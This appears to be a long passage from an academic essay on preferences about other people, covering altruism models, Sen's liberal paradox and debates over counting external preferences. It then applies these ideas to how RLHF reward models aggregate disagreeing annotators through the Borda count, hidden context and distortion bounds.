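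Even a system with a single solution can make a person's preferences hard to describe. Suppose Ben cares about Ana, and Ana and Clara care about each other, all with weights of 0.5. In the solution, each unit of direct benefit to Clara raises Ben's utility by a third of a unit. Heifetz and colleagues use a network of this shape to argue that a complete utility function can misrepresent the person, since Ben may never have heard of Clara. He could describe his preferences briefly and accurately by saying that he wants Ana to be happy, and he would be surprised to learn that his solved utility function includes a value for Clara's holidays.

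### "I want whatever you want"

People more often say that they want what somebody else wants, or that they don't, than give their concern for others a numerical weight. Suppose Ana and Ben are choosing between coffee and tea. Ana wants whatever Ben wants, and Ben wants the opposite of what Ana wants. If Ben wants coffee, so does Ana, which means Ben wants tea. But then Ana wants tea too, so Ben wants coffee. Both descriptions can be true only if neither of them prefers one drink to the other.

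If instead each person wants what the other wants, both could want coffee or both could want tea, and the two descriptions don't favour either outcome. Two polite friends have the same problem when each says "I'm happy with whatever you'd like". Each statement is clear, but together they don't determine where to eat.

Both problems disappear if we describe what Ana and Ben want in terms of what happens to both of them. Each can have either drink, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose Ana wants the same drink as Ben, and he wants a different one from her.

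| Outcome | Ana's ranking | Ben's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Both have coffee | joint first | joint last |
| Both have tea | joint first | joint last |
| Ana has coffee, Ben has tea | joint last | joint first |
| Ana has tea, Ben has coffee | joint last | joint first |

Each of them now has a complete and transitive ranking, which an ordinary utility function can represent. They still disagree, and if each orders separately, one of them will always wish they had ordered something else, but both preferences are definite. In the polite version, both rank the two matching outcomes above the two mismatched ones. Their preferences are clear there too, and the remaining practical problem is ending up with the same drink.

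The new description isn't quite equivalent to the old one, because wanting to drink what Ben drinks is different from wanting what he wants. If Ben wants tea but the café has run out and serves them both coffee, Ana gets the same drink as Ben, but she may be disappointed for him. The same problem arises with the father who wants his daughter to enjoy mathematics. An outcome in which she does her homework is easy to describe, but that description leaves out her enjoyment, which is what he cares about.

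To keep that part, the description has to include what each person would want if the other had no influence. Suppose Ana's own taste favours coffee over tea by 1 unit, and Ben's favours coffee by 2. Each then adjusts for the other's final preference with a weight of 0.5, Ana towards Ben's and Ben away from hers. If $d$ is how strongly each of them prefers coffee in the end,

$$d_{\text{Ana}} = 1 + 0.5\, d_{\text{Ben}}, \qquad d_{\text{Ben}} = 2 - 0.5\, d_{\text{Ana}}.$$

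The only solution is 1.6 for Ana and 1.2 for Ben, so both want coffee. Ben's wish to be different weakens his preference for coffee but doesn't reverse it. The conformist and the contrarian contradicted each other only because neither had a taste of their own and each copied or rejected the other's preference completely.

### Ray and Vohra's theorem

The weights in the linear model also affect how people behave. Ray and Vohra study games in which each person's payoff depends only on their own action and the others' payoffs. For example, Ben doesn't mind whether Ana takes up the piano or the violin, but he cares how happy it makes her.

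They ask when a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action, is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other combination of actions would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. In games generally, it often isn't. Ray and Vohra prove that in games of this kind it always is, provided three conditions hold:

- coherence: for every combination of actions, exactly one set of payoffs fits everyone's feelings, and sufficiently extreme payoffs do not reproduce themselves or grow as people react to each other;
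- subcoherence: the same is true when the payoffs of some people are held fixed and only the rest react;
- continuity: a tiny change in how others fare never makes a person's own payoff jump.

It makes no difference whether people love or hate each other, or love some and hate others. In the linear model with two people, it takes only a few lines to see why. Ana's utility rises with her own direct benefit as long as $ab$ is less than 1, so in equilibrium she has made that benefit as large as she can, and Ben has done the same with his. Suppose some other combination of actions would make both of them better off, with gains $g_A$ and $g_B$. Ana's direct benefit changes by $g_A - a g_B$, and since it was already as large as possible, this cannot be positive. So $g_A \le a g_B$, and in the same way $g_B \le b g_A$. Putting the two together gives $g_A \le ab\, g_A$, which is impossible if $ab$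 is less than 1. (The same argument works if only one of them gains and the other loses nothing.)

Ted Bergstrom devised an example for Ray and Vohra that shows what can happen when coherence fails. Hatfield and McCoy both like whiskey and loathe each other, and each gives the other's utility a weight of −2. Each can have up to one unit of whiskey. The equations have one solution, in which each man's utility is two thirds of his enemy's whiskey minus a third of his own. Drinking would lower a man's own utility, so both abstain and get a utility of 0. If both drank a full unit, each would get one third. The equilibrium is bad for both, but it rests on the same kind of perverse solution as the example with a weight of 1.2, in which getting more of a good thing makes a person worse off.

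The conditions are stricter than necessary. Heifetz and colleagues note that in the linear model with two people, Ray and Vohra's version of coherence requires both weights to be below 1 in absolute value. Some failures depend only on the choice of units. Weights of 1.6 and 0.4 fail the test, but doubling Ben's numbers turns them into 0.8 and 0.8, which pass, without changing the equilibria or which outcomes are Pareto optimal. No change of units makes the weights pass when strong love meets strong hatred, as with weights of 2 and −1, but Heifetz and colleagues prove that equilibria are Pareto optimal there too if payoffs vary smoothly.

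People who care about each other can still have conflicts to resolve. Suppose two flatmates each enjoy playing loud music and hate hearing the other's. Each is better off playing it whatever the other does, but both would prefer a quiet flat to one where both play, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The theorem doesn't apply, because the noise bothers each of them directly. Ray and Vohra show that one can write even a prisoner's dilemma as a game in which people respond only to each other's payoffs, but that doing so always violates either coherence or continuity. They don't claim that games meeting their conditions are common.

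Sharing also falls outside the theorem, because a gift affects the recipient directly as well as through the giver's happiness. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, two people divide one unit of a good, and the direct benefit of a share is its logarithm, so the same increase matters more to whoever has less. Say Ana has 90% and Ben 10%, and each gives the other's utility a weight of 0.5. Moving a tenth of the total from Ana to Ben would raise her utility from about −1.68 to −1.37 and his from −3.14 to −2.29, so both would welcome the change.

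### Describing people by how they respond to others

In all these models, a person's attitude to somebody else is fixed in advance or depends on a fixed trait. But people's attitudes often depend on each other's attitudes. Rosa, for example, is kind to people who are kind to her. If she meets someone exactly like herself, this description fits whether both are kind or both are unkind. It leaves out what she does when the other person's kindness depends on her own.

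Gul and Pesendorfer (2016), in *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, describe each person by a behavioural type, which combines observable characteristics, such as age or occupation, with a personality. The personality determines how the person responds to other people's types. This seems circular because those types also include personalities, but one way to avoid the problem is to build up the description in rounds.

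Suppose a population has three kinds of people. Some are kind to everybody, some are kind to nobody, and the rest are like Rosa. The first round of the description records only whether a person is always, never or sometimes kind. The second records how the person treats people with each of those three labels. Rosa is kind to people who are always or sometimes kind, but not to people who are never kind. Since people like Rosa are sometimes kind, we can tell that she is kind to them without knowing her full personality.

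The rounds don't always succeed. Suppose everyone belongs to one of two camps and is kind only to members of their own camp. After the first round, everyone is "sometimes kind". In the next round, everyone is kind to some of those who are sometimes kind and unkind to others. Further rounds add nothing, so they never reveal who belongs to which camp. Members of each camp need an observable characteristic, such as shirt colour, to recognise each other, because without one "I like people like me" doesn't identify whom the speaker likes.

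Gul and Pesendorfer define a general "canonical" space of types and give a condition for which collections of types are equivalent to parts of it. They also use types to distinguish true generosity from strategic generosity. Sobel draws a similar distinction with the story of Paul, an executive who sabotages his company's files after his boss, Marsha, dismisses him. If Paul does this to build a reputation that will benefit him later, he should be less likely to do it near retirement. If he is responding to unkindness for its own sake, his age shouldn't matter much, but whether Marsha had a choice should. A record that he destroyed the files fits both explanations, so it doesn't show what Paul would do to a boss who had no alternative.

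### Which of these preferences are well defined

A preference about what happens to other people is as well defined as any other. Someone who wants to earn more than their neighbours, to see a fair split or to drink what Ben drinks is ranking complete outcomes, and can state that ranking without knowing what the neighbours or Ben prefer. The same is true if the preference also depends on other people's fixed traits, as in Levine's model, though the person may be wrong about those traits.

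When a person's preference depends on how satisfied others are or what they want, whether it is well defined can depend on who those others are. Suppose Ana wants whatever Ben wants, and Clara wants whatever Ana wants. If Ben simply likes coffee, Ana and Clara both have definite preferences, because the chain ends with Ben, whose preference doesn't depend on anyone else's. If Ben instead wants whatever Clara wants, none of the three has a definite preference, although Ana's and Clara's attitudes haven't changed. So examining Ana alone doesn't always show whether she has a definite preference.

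A circle does no harm if everyone in it also has tastes or benefits of their own and their concern for one another is weak enough that reactions die out. If the circle only has to yield a single consistent answer, love and ill will can be stronger, as long as they don't reinforce each other. (A consistent answer does not settle the ethical question of whether a group should give weight to a preference like Ben's wish to differ from Ana.) Outside these limits, more information about how the people feel about each other may not help. The two polite friends outside the restaurant could explain their attitudes all evening, but they can't choose a restaurant until at least one of them says what they would eat alone.

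## Which preferences about other people should count

Suppose Ana and Ben each give Clara's utility a weight of 0.5, while Clara cares only about herself. If $v$ stands for direct benefit, as before, Ana's utility is $v_A + 0.5v_C$, Ben's is $v_B + 0.5v_C$ and Clara's is $v_C$. Adding them up gives

$$v_A + v_B + 2v_C.$$

Clara's enjoyment therefore counts twice as much as the same enjoyment for Ana or Ben. The preferences don't depend on each other in a circle, and we can assume they are measured in a common unit, so the calculation is valid. But people can dispute whether a group should decide this way.

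### Whether being loved should give someone more weight

Say the three are planning an evening out. Ana and Ben would each get 2 units of direct benefit from a football match, Clara would get 3 from a concert, and nobody would benefit directly from the other event. Direct benefits favour the match by 4 to 3. But Clara's 3 units are also worth 1.5 to each of Ana and Ben, so total utility favours the concert by 6 to 4. Ana and Ben would both still pick the match, since each would get 2 units from it and only 1.5 from the concert.

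One objection is that Clara wins because she is popular, and somebody with the same tastes but no friends would have lost. Adding up utilities also puts generous people at a disadvantage. Suppose the eldest of three sisters gives each of the others' utilities a weight of 0.4, while the younger two give each of their sisters' utilities a weight of 0.2. In the total, the eldest's direct benefit counts 1.88 times and each younger sister's 2.19 times. A sister who cared about nobody would count most. Having each sister consider only the others' direct benefits, and ignore whom they care about in turn, doesn't help much, since the figures are then 1.4 and 1.6.

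The other side replies that the eldest sister isn't losing anything she wants, because she cares about her sisters and a decision that helps them also satisfies her. Ignoring this kind of concern can even lead to a choice that everybody likes less than an alternative. Suppose two parents and a child are choosing a film. An action film would give each parent 2 units and the child nothing, while a cartoon would give the child 3 and the parents nothing. If each parent gives the child's utility a weight of 1, all three prefer the cartoon, the parents by 3 to 2. But counting only direct benefits would select the action film, by 4 to 3.

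The film example seems to me a good reason to count some altruistic preferences, but it doesn't settle what to do about the match and the concert, where people disagree. In practice, if people get more influence by appearing selfish, a group might also decide to ignore what they say about their concern for others, even if it would count concern it could observe directly.

### Turning concern for others into votes

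Salehi-Abari and Boutilier (2014), in *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks*, count people's concern for each other. Each person divides a total weight of 1 between themselves and other people. In the local model, people care about their friends' own tastes. In the global model, they care about their friends' overall satisfaction, which depends on the satisfaction of their friends' friends, and so on. Both models turn the decision into a weighted vote, with each person's weight calculated from how much people care about each other. People only report their own tastes and how much they care about each friend, so they don't need to know what their friends want.

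In the local model, a person's voting weight is the sum of the weights that everyone, including that person, gives to that person's tastes. The global model requires solving equations like those for Ana and Ben's circle. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier illustrate both models with four people and three options.

| Person | Own ranking | Whom the person cares about | Local weight | Global weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
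| 1 | a, b, c | self 0.4, person 2 0.2, person 3 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | a, c, b | self 0.2, person 1 0.1, person 3 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 3 | b, a, c | self 0.2, person 1 0.2, person 4 0.6 | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| 4 | c, b, a | self 0.8, person 3 0.2 | 1.40 | 2.36 |

Give each person's favourite 2 points, their second choice 1 and their last choice 0. If everyone's vote counts equally, a wins with 5 points to 4 for b and 3 for c. With the local weights, b wins with 5.1 points to 3.7 for a and 3.2 for c. With the global weights, c wins with 5.0 points to 4.4 for b and 2.6 for a. (The longer version of the paper, Salehi-Abari, Boutilier and Larson (2019), in *Empathetic Decision Making in Social Networks*, gives 3.3 for a in the local model, but its weights imply 3.7. The winner is the same.)

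Person 4 cares least about others and ends up with 59% of the total weight, because persons 1 and 2 care about person 3, who cares about person 4. Once each person's concern for others is included, persons 2, 3 and 4 all prefer c to both a and b, although person 3 does so only narrowly and ranks c last on taste alone. So while the weighting looks like an extreme case of the double counting that critics object to, anyone who thinks the group should choose a or b has to explain why it should overrule three of its four members.

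Salehi-Abari and Boutilier also simulated groups of 1,000 people, each of whom gave their own tastes a weight of 0.25 and divided the rest among their contacts. With five options and random rankings, ignoring concern for others led to the wrong choice 58% of the time if the local model was true and 51% if the global one was. With rankings from real ballots in an Irish election, the figures ranged from 23 to 46%, depending on the model and the scoring rule. The wrong choices in the election data were only slightly worse than the best option, on average by 1 to 3% of the difference between the best option and the worst, compared with 22 to 29% for the random rankings.

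These simulations assume a degree of concern for others and show how much it would matter, but they don't measure how much concern people actually have. The results probably also depend heavily on a few well-connected people. In the local model, someone who is the only contact of 40 others gets a weight of at least 0.25 + 40 × 0.75 = 30.25.

The method doesn't allow negative weights, so it keeps people's preferences about each other only where they are friendly. Salehi-Abari and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out groups whose members are spiteful or envious. *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (2025), which builds on their work, also assumes that nobody is jealous or malicious.

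### Two people and one book

The family could try a compromise, but it can produce a cycle. If all three prefer one film to another, they go by that, and otherwise they compare direct benefits. Suppose there is also a documentary, which would give one parent 3.5 units and the others nothing. The family disagrees about whether it is better than the action film and whether it is better than the cartoon, so they compare direct benefits. These put the action film above the documentary by 4 to 3.5 and the documentary above the cartoon by 3.5 to 3. Everyone prefers the cartoon to the action film, which completes the cycle.

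*The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) proved that a similar conflict can arise without any numbers. Sen started from the idea that some matters are a person's own business, such as whether to sleep on one's back or belly, even if most people have a view about them. His example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it (a), Lewd reads it (b), or nobody does (c).

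| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | c: nobody reads it | a: Prude reads it | b: Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | a: Prude reads it | b: Lewd reads it | c: nobody reads it |

Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more. The cycle then follows in three steps:

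1. The choice between a and c is only about whether Prude reads the book, so it should be up to him. He prefers c, so c ranks above a.
2. The choice between b and c is only about whether Lewd reads it, so it should be up to him. He prefers b, so b ranks above c.
3. Both prefer a to b, so a ranks above b.

Whichever outcome the group picks, another one ranks above it. Sen proved that no rule can always avoid such cycles while meeting three conditions: it works for all possible preferences (universal domain), it respects unanimous preferences (weak Pareto), and it lets at least two people each decide between at least one pair of options (minimal liberalism). Unlike Arrow's theorem, this result holds even when the rule can use information about how strongly people feel. If we knew that Lewd cared ten times as much as Prude, the three conditions would still conflict, because they depend only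 on who prefers what.

### Ways out of the paradox

One response is to weaken the liberal condition. Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham argued in 1971 that liberalism includes no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choice affects the welfare of others. Lewd's reading upsets Prude, so on this view no liberal principle protects it. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, answered that a liberal principle limited in this way would protect people's freedom only as long as nobody objected. It would not help minorities or anyone who wanted privacy, and it would add nothing to the Pareto condition. His reply is convincing, since people rarely need a right to do what nobody objects to.

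Another response is to let people trade their rights. If Prude and Lewd each decide about their own reading, Lewd will read the book and Prude won't, which is outcome b. Both prefer outcome a, in which Prude reads it and Lewd doesn't, so they could agree to that. But Prude would have a reason to stop reading, and enforcing the agreement would mean checking what he reads in private.

Another possibility is that Sen described rights wrongly. Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that rights let people fix certain features of the world, such as what they read, and that society then chooses only among the outcomes that remain. James Buchanan, whose paper Erasmo reviews in *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal*, also objected to treating rights as power over how society ranks whole outcomes. If rights only give people control over their own actions, the cycle disappears and the outcome is b. But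 this still conflicts with the Pareto condition, because both people would still prefer a to b.

The most relevant response is to set aside preferences about other people's private choices. If we count only each person's preferences about his own reading, Prude wants not to read the book and Lewd wants to read it. Prude then has no reason to prefer a to b, so the unanimous preference disappears and b wins. Sen showed in 1976 that the conflict can be resolved if just one person asks that their own preferences count only where they are compatible with other people's rights.

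Finally, one can hope that people won't have such preferences. Sen suggested in 1970 that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for collective choice than on people coming to respect each other's personal choices. But *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* argues that followers of the philosopher Philip Pettit can't easily rely on this solution, because they think people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. Lewd would hardly be free in that sense if he could read the book only because Prude happened not to mind.

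### Proposals to leave some preferences out

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a broader argument in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) against counting external preferences. These are preferences about what others get to have or do, whereas personal preferences are about what people get to have or do themselves. Suppose a town has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who don't swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Dworkin argued that counting their preferences counts the swimmers twice. If other people's opposition to the theatre as immoral also counts, theatregoers lose out because their neighbours disapprove of how they live. Dworkin held that utilitarianism is attractive because it treats everyone as an equal, and that counting external preferences undermines this by making people's chances of getting what they want depend on how much others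 like or respect them.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that this isn't double counting, because a swimmer and an admirer of swimmers are two people, and each of their preferences counts once. He argued that ignoring the admirer's preference would count the admirer for less than everyone else. Hart seems right that no preference is counted twice, but Dworkin's concern about equality doesn't depend on double counting. The sum $v_A + v_B + 2v_C$ counts each of the three utilities once, but it still gives Clara's enjoyment twice the weight of Ana's.

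The two kinds of preference are also hard to tell apart. Dworkin's example was a white law student who prefers white classmates. That preference is formally about the student's own surroundings, but it may depend entirely on contempt for other people. Dworkin concluded that political decisions cannot in practice filter out external preferences, and that society should instead give people rights against decisions those preferences are likely to determine.

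In a 1977 essay, John Harsanyi, whose theorem about weighted sums came up earlier, proposed excluding only antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that our obligation to help others get what they want rests on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another. A malicious person's other preferences would still count. Harsanyi later favoured excluding all external preferences, including friendly ones, partly because people with many well-wishers would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

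In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin compared counting all of a society's preferences and then blocking certain results, for example through constitutional rights, with filtering the preferences before adding them up. He defended filtering, arguing in part that people do some of it themselves. A voter who has to give reasons in public may drop a demand that would sound merely spiteful. People may also wish they didn't have certain desires, which is the kind of metapreference Hirschman described.

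### Whether exclusion needs a standard from outside

Critics can object that all these proposals rely on moral judgements that don't come from the people whose preferences are being considered. One citizen might want poor children in another town to have free school meals, while another wants people in that town to stop practising their religion. Both preferences are external, and most people who would exclude the second would like to keep the first. But to separate them, someone has to decide which preferences are decent, and if we trust that person's moral judgement, it is unclear why we should consult anyone's preferences at all.

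Dworkin and Harsanyi can reply that their standards are the same ones that justify consulting preferences at all. If we add up preferences because everyone matters equally, we have a reason not to count a preference that some people should matter less, and if we do it out of goodwill, we have a reason not to count malicious preferences. Counting every preference also needs a moral justification, so it doesn't avoid relying on moral standards.

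This works better for excluding hostile preferences than loving ones. The parents who want their child to enjoy the film don't think anyone else matters less, even though their preference gives the child more weight. Goodin's appeal to people's own second thoughts relies least on outside standards, but it fails when people have no second thoughts. Someone who despises his neighbours and is content to do so has no metapreference that would exclude his contempt.

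### Russell on malice, envy and pride

The computer scientist Stuart Russell considers the same question for AI systems that act on behalf of many people. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he assumes that people care about their own well-being and, to some extent, about other people's, either positively (altruism) or negatively (malice). Russell follows Harsanyi on malice, and thinks designers may reasonably build AI systems to ignore the pleasure people take in others' suffering.

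Envy and pride are more difficult. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be Ana's and Ben's well-being, leaving out what they feel about each other. Suppose Ana cares about Ben with strength $c$, minds being behind him with strength $e$ (envy), and enjoys being ahead of him with strength $p$ (pride). Russell's model of her utility is then

$$U_A = w_A + c\,w_B - e\,(w_B - w_A) + p\,(w_A - w_B) = (1+e+p)\,w_A + (c-e-p)\,w_B.$$

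If $c$ is 0.3 and $e$ and $p$ are both 0.2, her utility is $1.4w_A - 0.1w_B$. Ana is fond of Ben, but other things being equal, she is slightly better off when he is worse off. As Russell points out, envy and pride have the same effect on the weight of Ben's well-being as malice would. But they are much more common than sadism, and many people's self-esteem depends on comparisons with others, so ignoring envy and pride would affect far more of what people want than ignoring sadism would.

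How an AI system ignores envy and pride also matters. If it simply replaced the −0.1 weight on Ben's well-being with zero, Ana's own well-being would still have a weight of 1.4, so she would gain influence by being envious and proud. Removing both feelings from the formula leaves $w_A + 0.3w_B$, which restores her fondness for Ben. But her choices reveal only the ratio between the original weights, 1.4 and −0.1, and that ratio would be the same if she were neither envious nor proud and felt a mild malice of about −0.07 towards him. A system that learned only from her choices therefore couldn't tell whether she was fond of Ben or mildly malicious towards him.

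A system that left out envy and pride would sometimes overrule people about their own lives. If someone in the Harvard survey chose the smaller income in order to be ahead of others, a system that ignored comparisons with other people would give them the larger income they had turned down.

### Nosy preferences in content moderation

*Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on machine learning from human preferences, applies Sen's result to AI systems. It calls preferences about outcomes for other people "nosy", such as not wanting others to see bomb-making instructions, wanting to protect people from their own choices, and wanting AI systems not to deceive users. The chapter argues that such preferences are everywhere in content moderation, and that when users have them, it may be impossible to respect both individual autonomy and unanimous preferences.

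The chapter's definition of nosy preferences covers very different cases. Someone who doesn't want a stranger to have bomb-making instructions may be worried about being blown up, while Prude is worried about what Lewd reads. A developer who set aside all nosy preferences would ignore both concerns. To count the first but not the second, the developer has to judge whether a choice harms other people or merely displeases them.

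Sen's conditions also apply more naturally to some AI products than to others. If Prude and Lewd each have their own assistant, Prude's can refuse to write erotic stories while Lewd's writes them, and each user decides what he reads. A post on a social network reaches both of them, so somebody first has to decide whether it belongs to the writer's private sphere or the reader's. The chapter's example of a conflict between free expression and a safe environment is of this kind. Such a conflict can arise even if nobody is nosy, because the writer cares about being able to post and the reader cares about what appears on their screen.

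Ordinary feedback rarely contains the information these proposals would need. An annotator who rejects an erotic story that somebody else requested might find it badly written, might not want to read such stories, or might think nobody should read them. Only the last is a nosy preference, but the recorded feedback is the same in all three cases.

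## What one reward model learns from people who disagree

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the person is or why they rejected a story. A model that doesn't know who is choosing still has to give each answer a single score, so it has to combine people's preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out the rule it uses to combine them.

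### How pooled choices become a Borda count

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always picks the answer they rank higher, and the developer shows every pair equally often. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but the Bradley–Terry model gives the highest score to B.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
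|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The scores are in the same order as the average win rates and the Borda count, which adds up steps in people's rankings. The majority puts A one step above B, while the minority puts B two steps above A, because C comes between them. Among 100 annotators, that makes 60 steps in favour of A and 80 in favour of B. If the developer removes C, everyone's preference counts for one step, and A wins by 60 to 40.

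So each member of the minority had twice as much influence on the contest between A and B as each member of the majority, only because the developer included C. Whether this changes the result depends on the other annotators. If the groups were 70% and 30%, A would win by 70 steps to 60.

The proof is short. Write $P(y \succ z)$ for the share of comparisons in which annotators pick $y$ over $z$, and count every answer as beating itself half the time. At the lowest point of the loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference. Working out the slope for the score $r(y)$ shows that this happens when the model's predicted average win rate for $y$ equals the actual one:

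$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{z} P(y \succ z),$$

where $m$ is the number of answers. The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side rises with $r(y)$, and it is the same function of the score for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse. In the example, the fitted model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time and C 82% of the time. The true figures are 40% and 100%, so both predictions are wrong, but they have the right average.

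*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments and reports that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF and to hidden context.

They also point out that the Borda count can reward people for misreporting their preferences. If slightly more than a third of the majority in the example pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls below 60% and A wins.

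### When the result holds

The theorem assumes a finite list of answers, unlimited comparisons, equal sampling of all pairs and a model that can give each answer any score. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores so that a best fit always exists, and the penalty doesn't change the order of the answers.

If some answers come up more often than others, the win rates become weighted averages. B then stays ahead of A only if C makes up more than a fifth of the answers the developer draws for comparison. The ranking also depends on how the developer processes the labels. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This leads to a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. In the example, A would win both of its contests and get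 the highest reward.

Real reward models don't meet the last condition, because they compute every score from the same parameters, so adjusting one score also changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, as a result, the best-fitting model can score one answer above another that every annotator prefers. This happens in some cases where the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, but never with the Borda count. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

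### How far the reward can be from average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80% of users and each lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2, but 80% of the choices favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

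If the low-income students gained only 3 units, mentioning the grant would lower average utility by 0.2, but everyone would make the same choices as before. No method could use such choices, however many it had, to tell the two populations apart.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward ranks answers in the same order as average utility if people's departures from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same distribution for every answer (with a mild condition on its shape). That might be roughly true of many small differences in taste, but it isn't true of the grant, which matters enormously to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

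The problem can also arise when no majority outvotes people with more at stake. Suppose the 60% in the earlier example value A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. The averages are 0.6 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.36 for C. In every pair, the majority prefers the answer with the higher average, but B still gets the highest reward.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the reward favours an answer that nobody likes much. Three equally large groups rate summaries. One group values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another has the same values in the opposite order, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Short and long summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones only 1, but the medium summary narrowly has the highest Borda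 score, winning 50.3% of its comparisons.

The same researchers also used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to test how much the result depends on which options the developer samples. They estimated how much different political groups favoured each answer to a question, then varied how often each answer would come up for comparison. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough. These figures are only a rough guide to feedback on AI systems, because survey respondents mostly describe themselves. Someone who says they are "not at all likely" to buy an electric car, for example, hasn't compared that answer with the alternatives.

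### What a developer needs to know about annotators

Shirali and colleagues argue that average reward is the natural target for a single model. A group's choices don't determine the zero point of its scores. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores doesn't change which answer has the highest average, but it can change which group counts as worst off and therefore which answer a maximin rule picks. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards avoids this problem, and they usually see no reason to weight people unequally.

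The argument requires comparable units for different groups, but the model's only unit comes from how consistently people choose, which may not match how much they have at stake. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of rule is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Even under their assumptions, a developer can't learn the average reward from anonymous choices. How closely the developer can estimate it depends on what else the data contain.

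A developer who knows which choices came from the same person can make an approximate correction. These linked choices help to distinguish firm disagreement between people from wavering by one person. Shirali and colleagues use them to estimate how much people's preferences vary, then adjust the training loss based on that estimate.

If the developer has a choice from every group on every pair, the average can be learned exactly. Suppose one group's gap between two answers is 3 in favour of the first, and the other group's gap is 1 in favour of the second. They pick the first answer 95% and 27% of the time. Pooling these choices gives a gap of only 0.45, although the average gap is 1. But both groups pick the first answer in 25.6% of cases and both pick the second in 3.5%, and

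$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{0.256}{0.035} \approx 1.$$

This works because multiplying the groups' odds adds up their gaps. But the method uses only the 29% of cases in which the groups agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, every loss function of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must discard the cases in which the groups disagree.

They tested the method by training the language model Llama-3-8B on real pairs of chatbot answers, labeled by simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length exchanges. With pooled labels, the reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average reward. When the labels came from repeated sampling until all three groups agreed, the figure rose to 93.9%. For models trained directly on the choices, without a separate reward model, it rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. Pooling did better here than the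 theory might suggest, though the simulation covered only disagreement about length.

### The worst-case loss

Social choice theorists use a ratio called distortion to measure how much utility a rule can lose. Distortion is the highest average utility that any option offers, divided by the average utility of the option the rule chooses, in the worst case that fits the data.

Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people pick an answer with probability $\sigma(\beta \times \text{gap})$, where the gap is that answer's utility minus the other's and a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. With $\beta = 10$, let 55% of people value answer X at 0.3 and answer Y at 0, while 45% value Y at 1 and X at 0. The first group picks X 95% of the time and the second almost never does, so X wins 52% of comparisons. But the average utility of X is 0.165 and that of Y is 0.45, 2.7 times as high.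 People's choices reveal less about strong preferences when they act more reliably on slight ones. If $\beta$ were 20, for example, the first group would still pick X 95% of the time while valuing it at only 0.15, and the ratio would be 5.5.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang derived general bounds on distortion in 2025, which Halpern and colleagues summarise. The worst-case distortion of the answer with the highest Borda score grows at least in proportion to $\beta$ and at most in proportion to $\beta^2$. When $\beta$ is large and each annotator makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below about $\beta/2$.

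Nash learning from human feedback is one method that achieves this best possible guarantee. It skips the reward model and trains a system whose answers do as well as possible in direct comparisons with those of any other system. In the example with A, B and C, it would always give answer A, which beats both others. If majority preferences form a cycle, as they did with coffee, juice and tea, it would give each answer a third of the time. But it would still choose X over Y, because it too counts only how often people pick each answer. These bounds are for the worst case, so we can't infer from them how much utility a typical reward model loses.

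### Near-copies of the same answer

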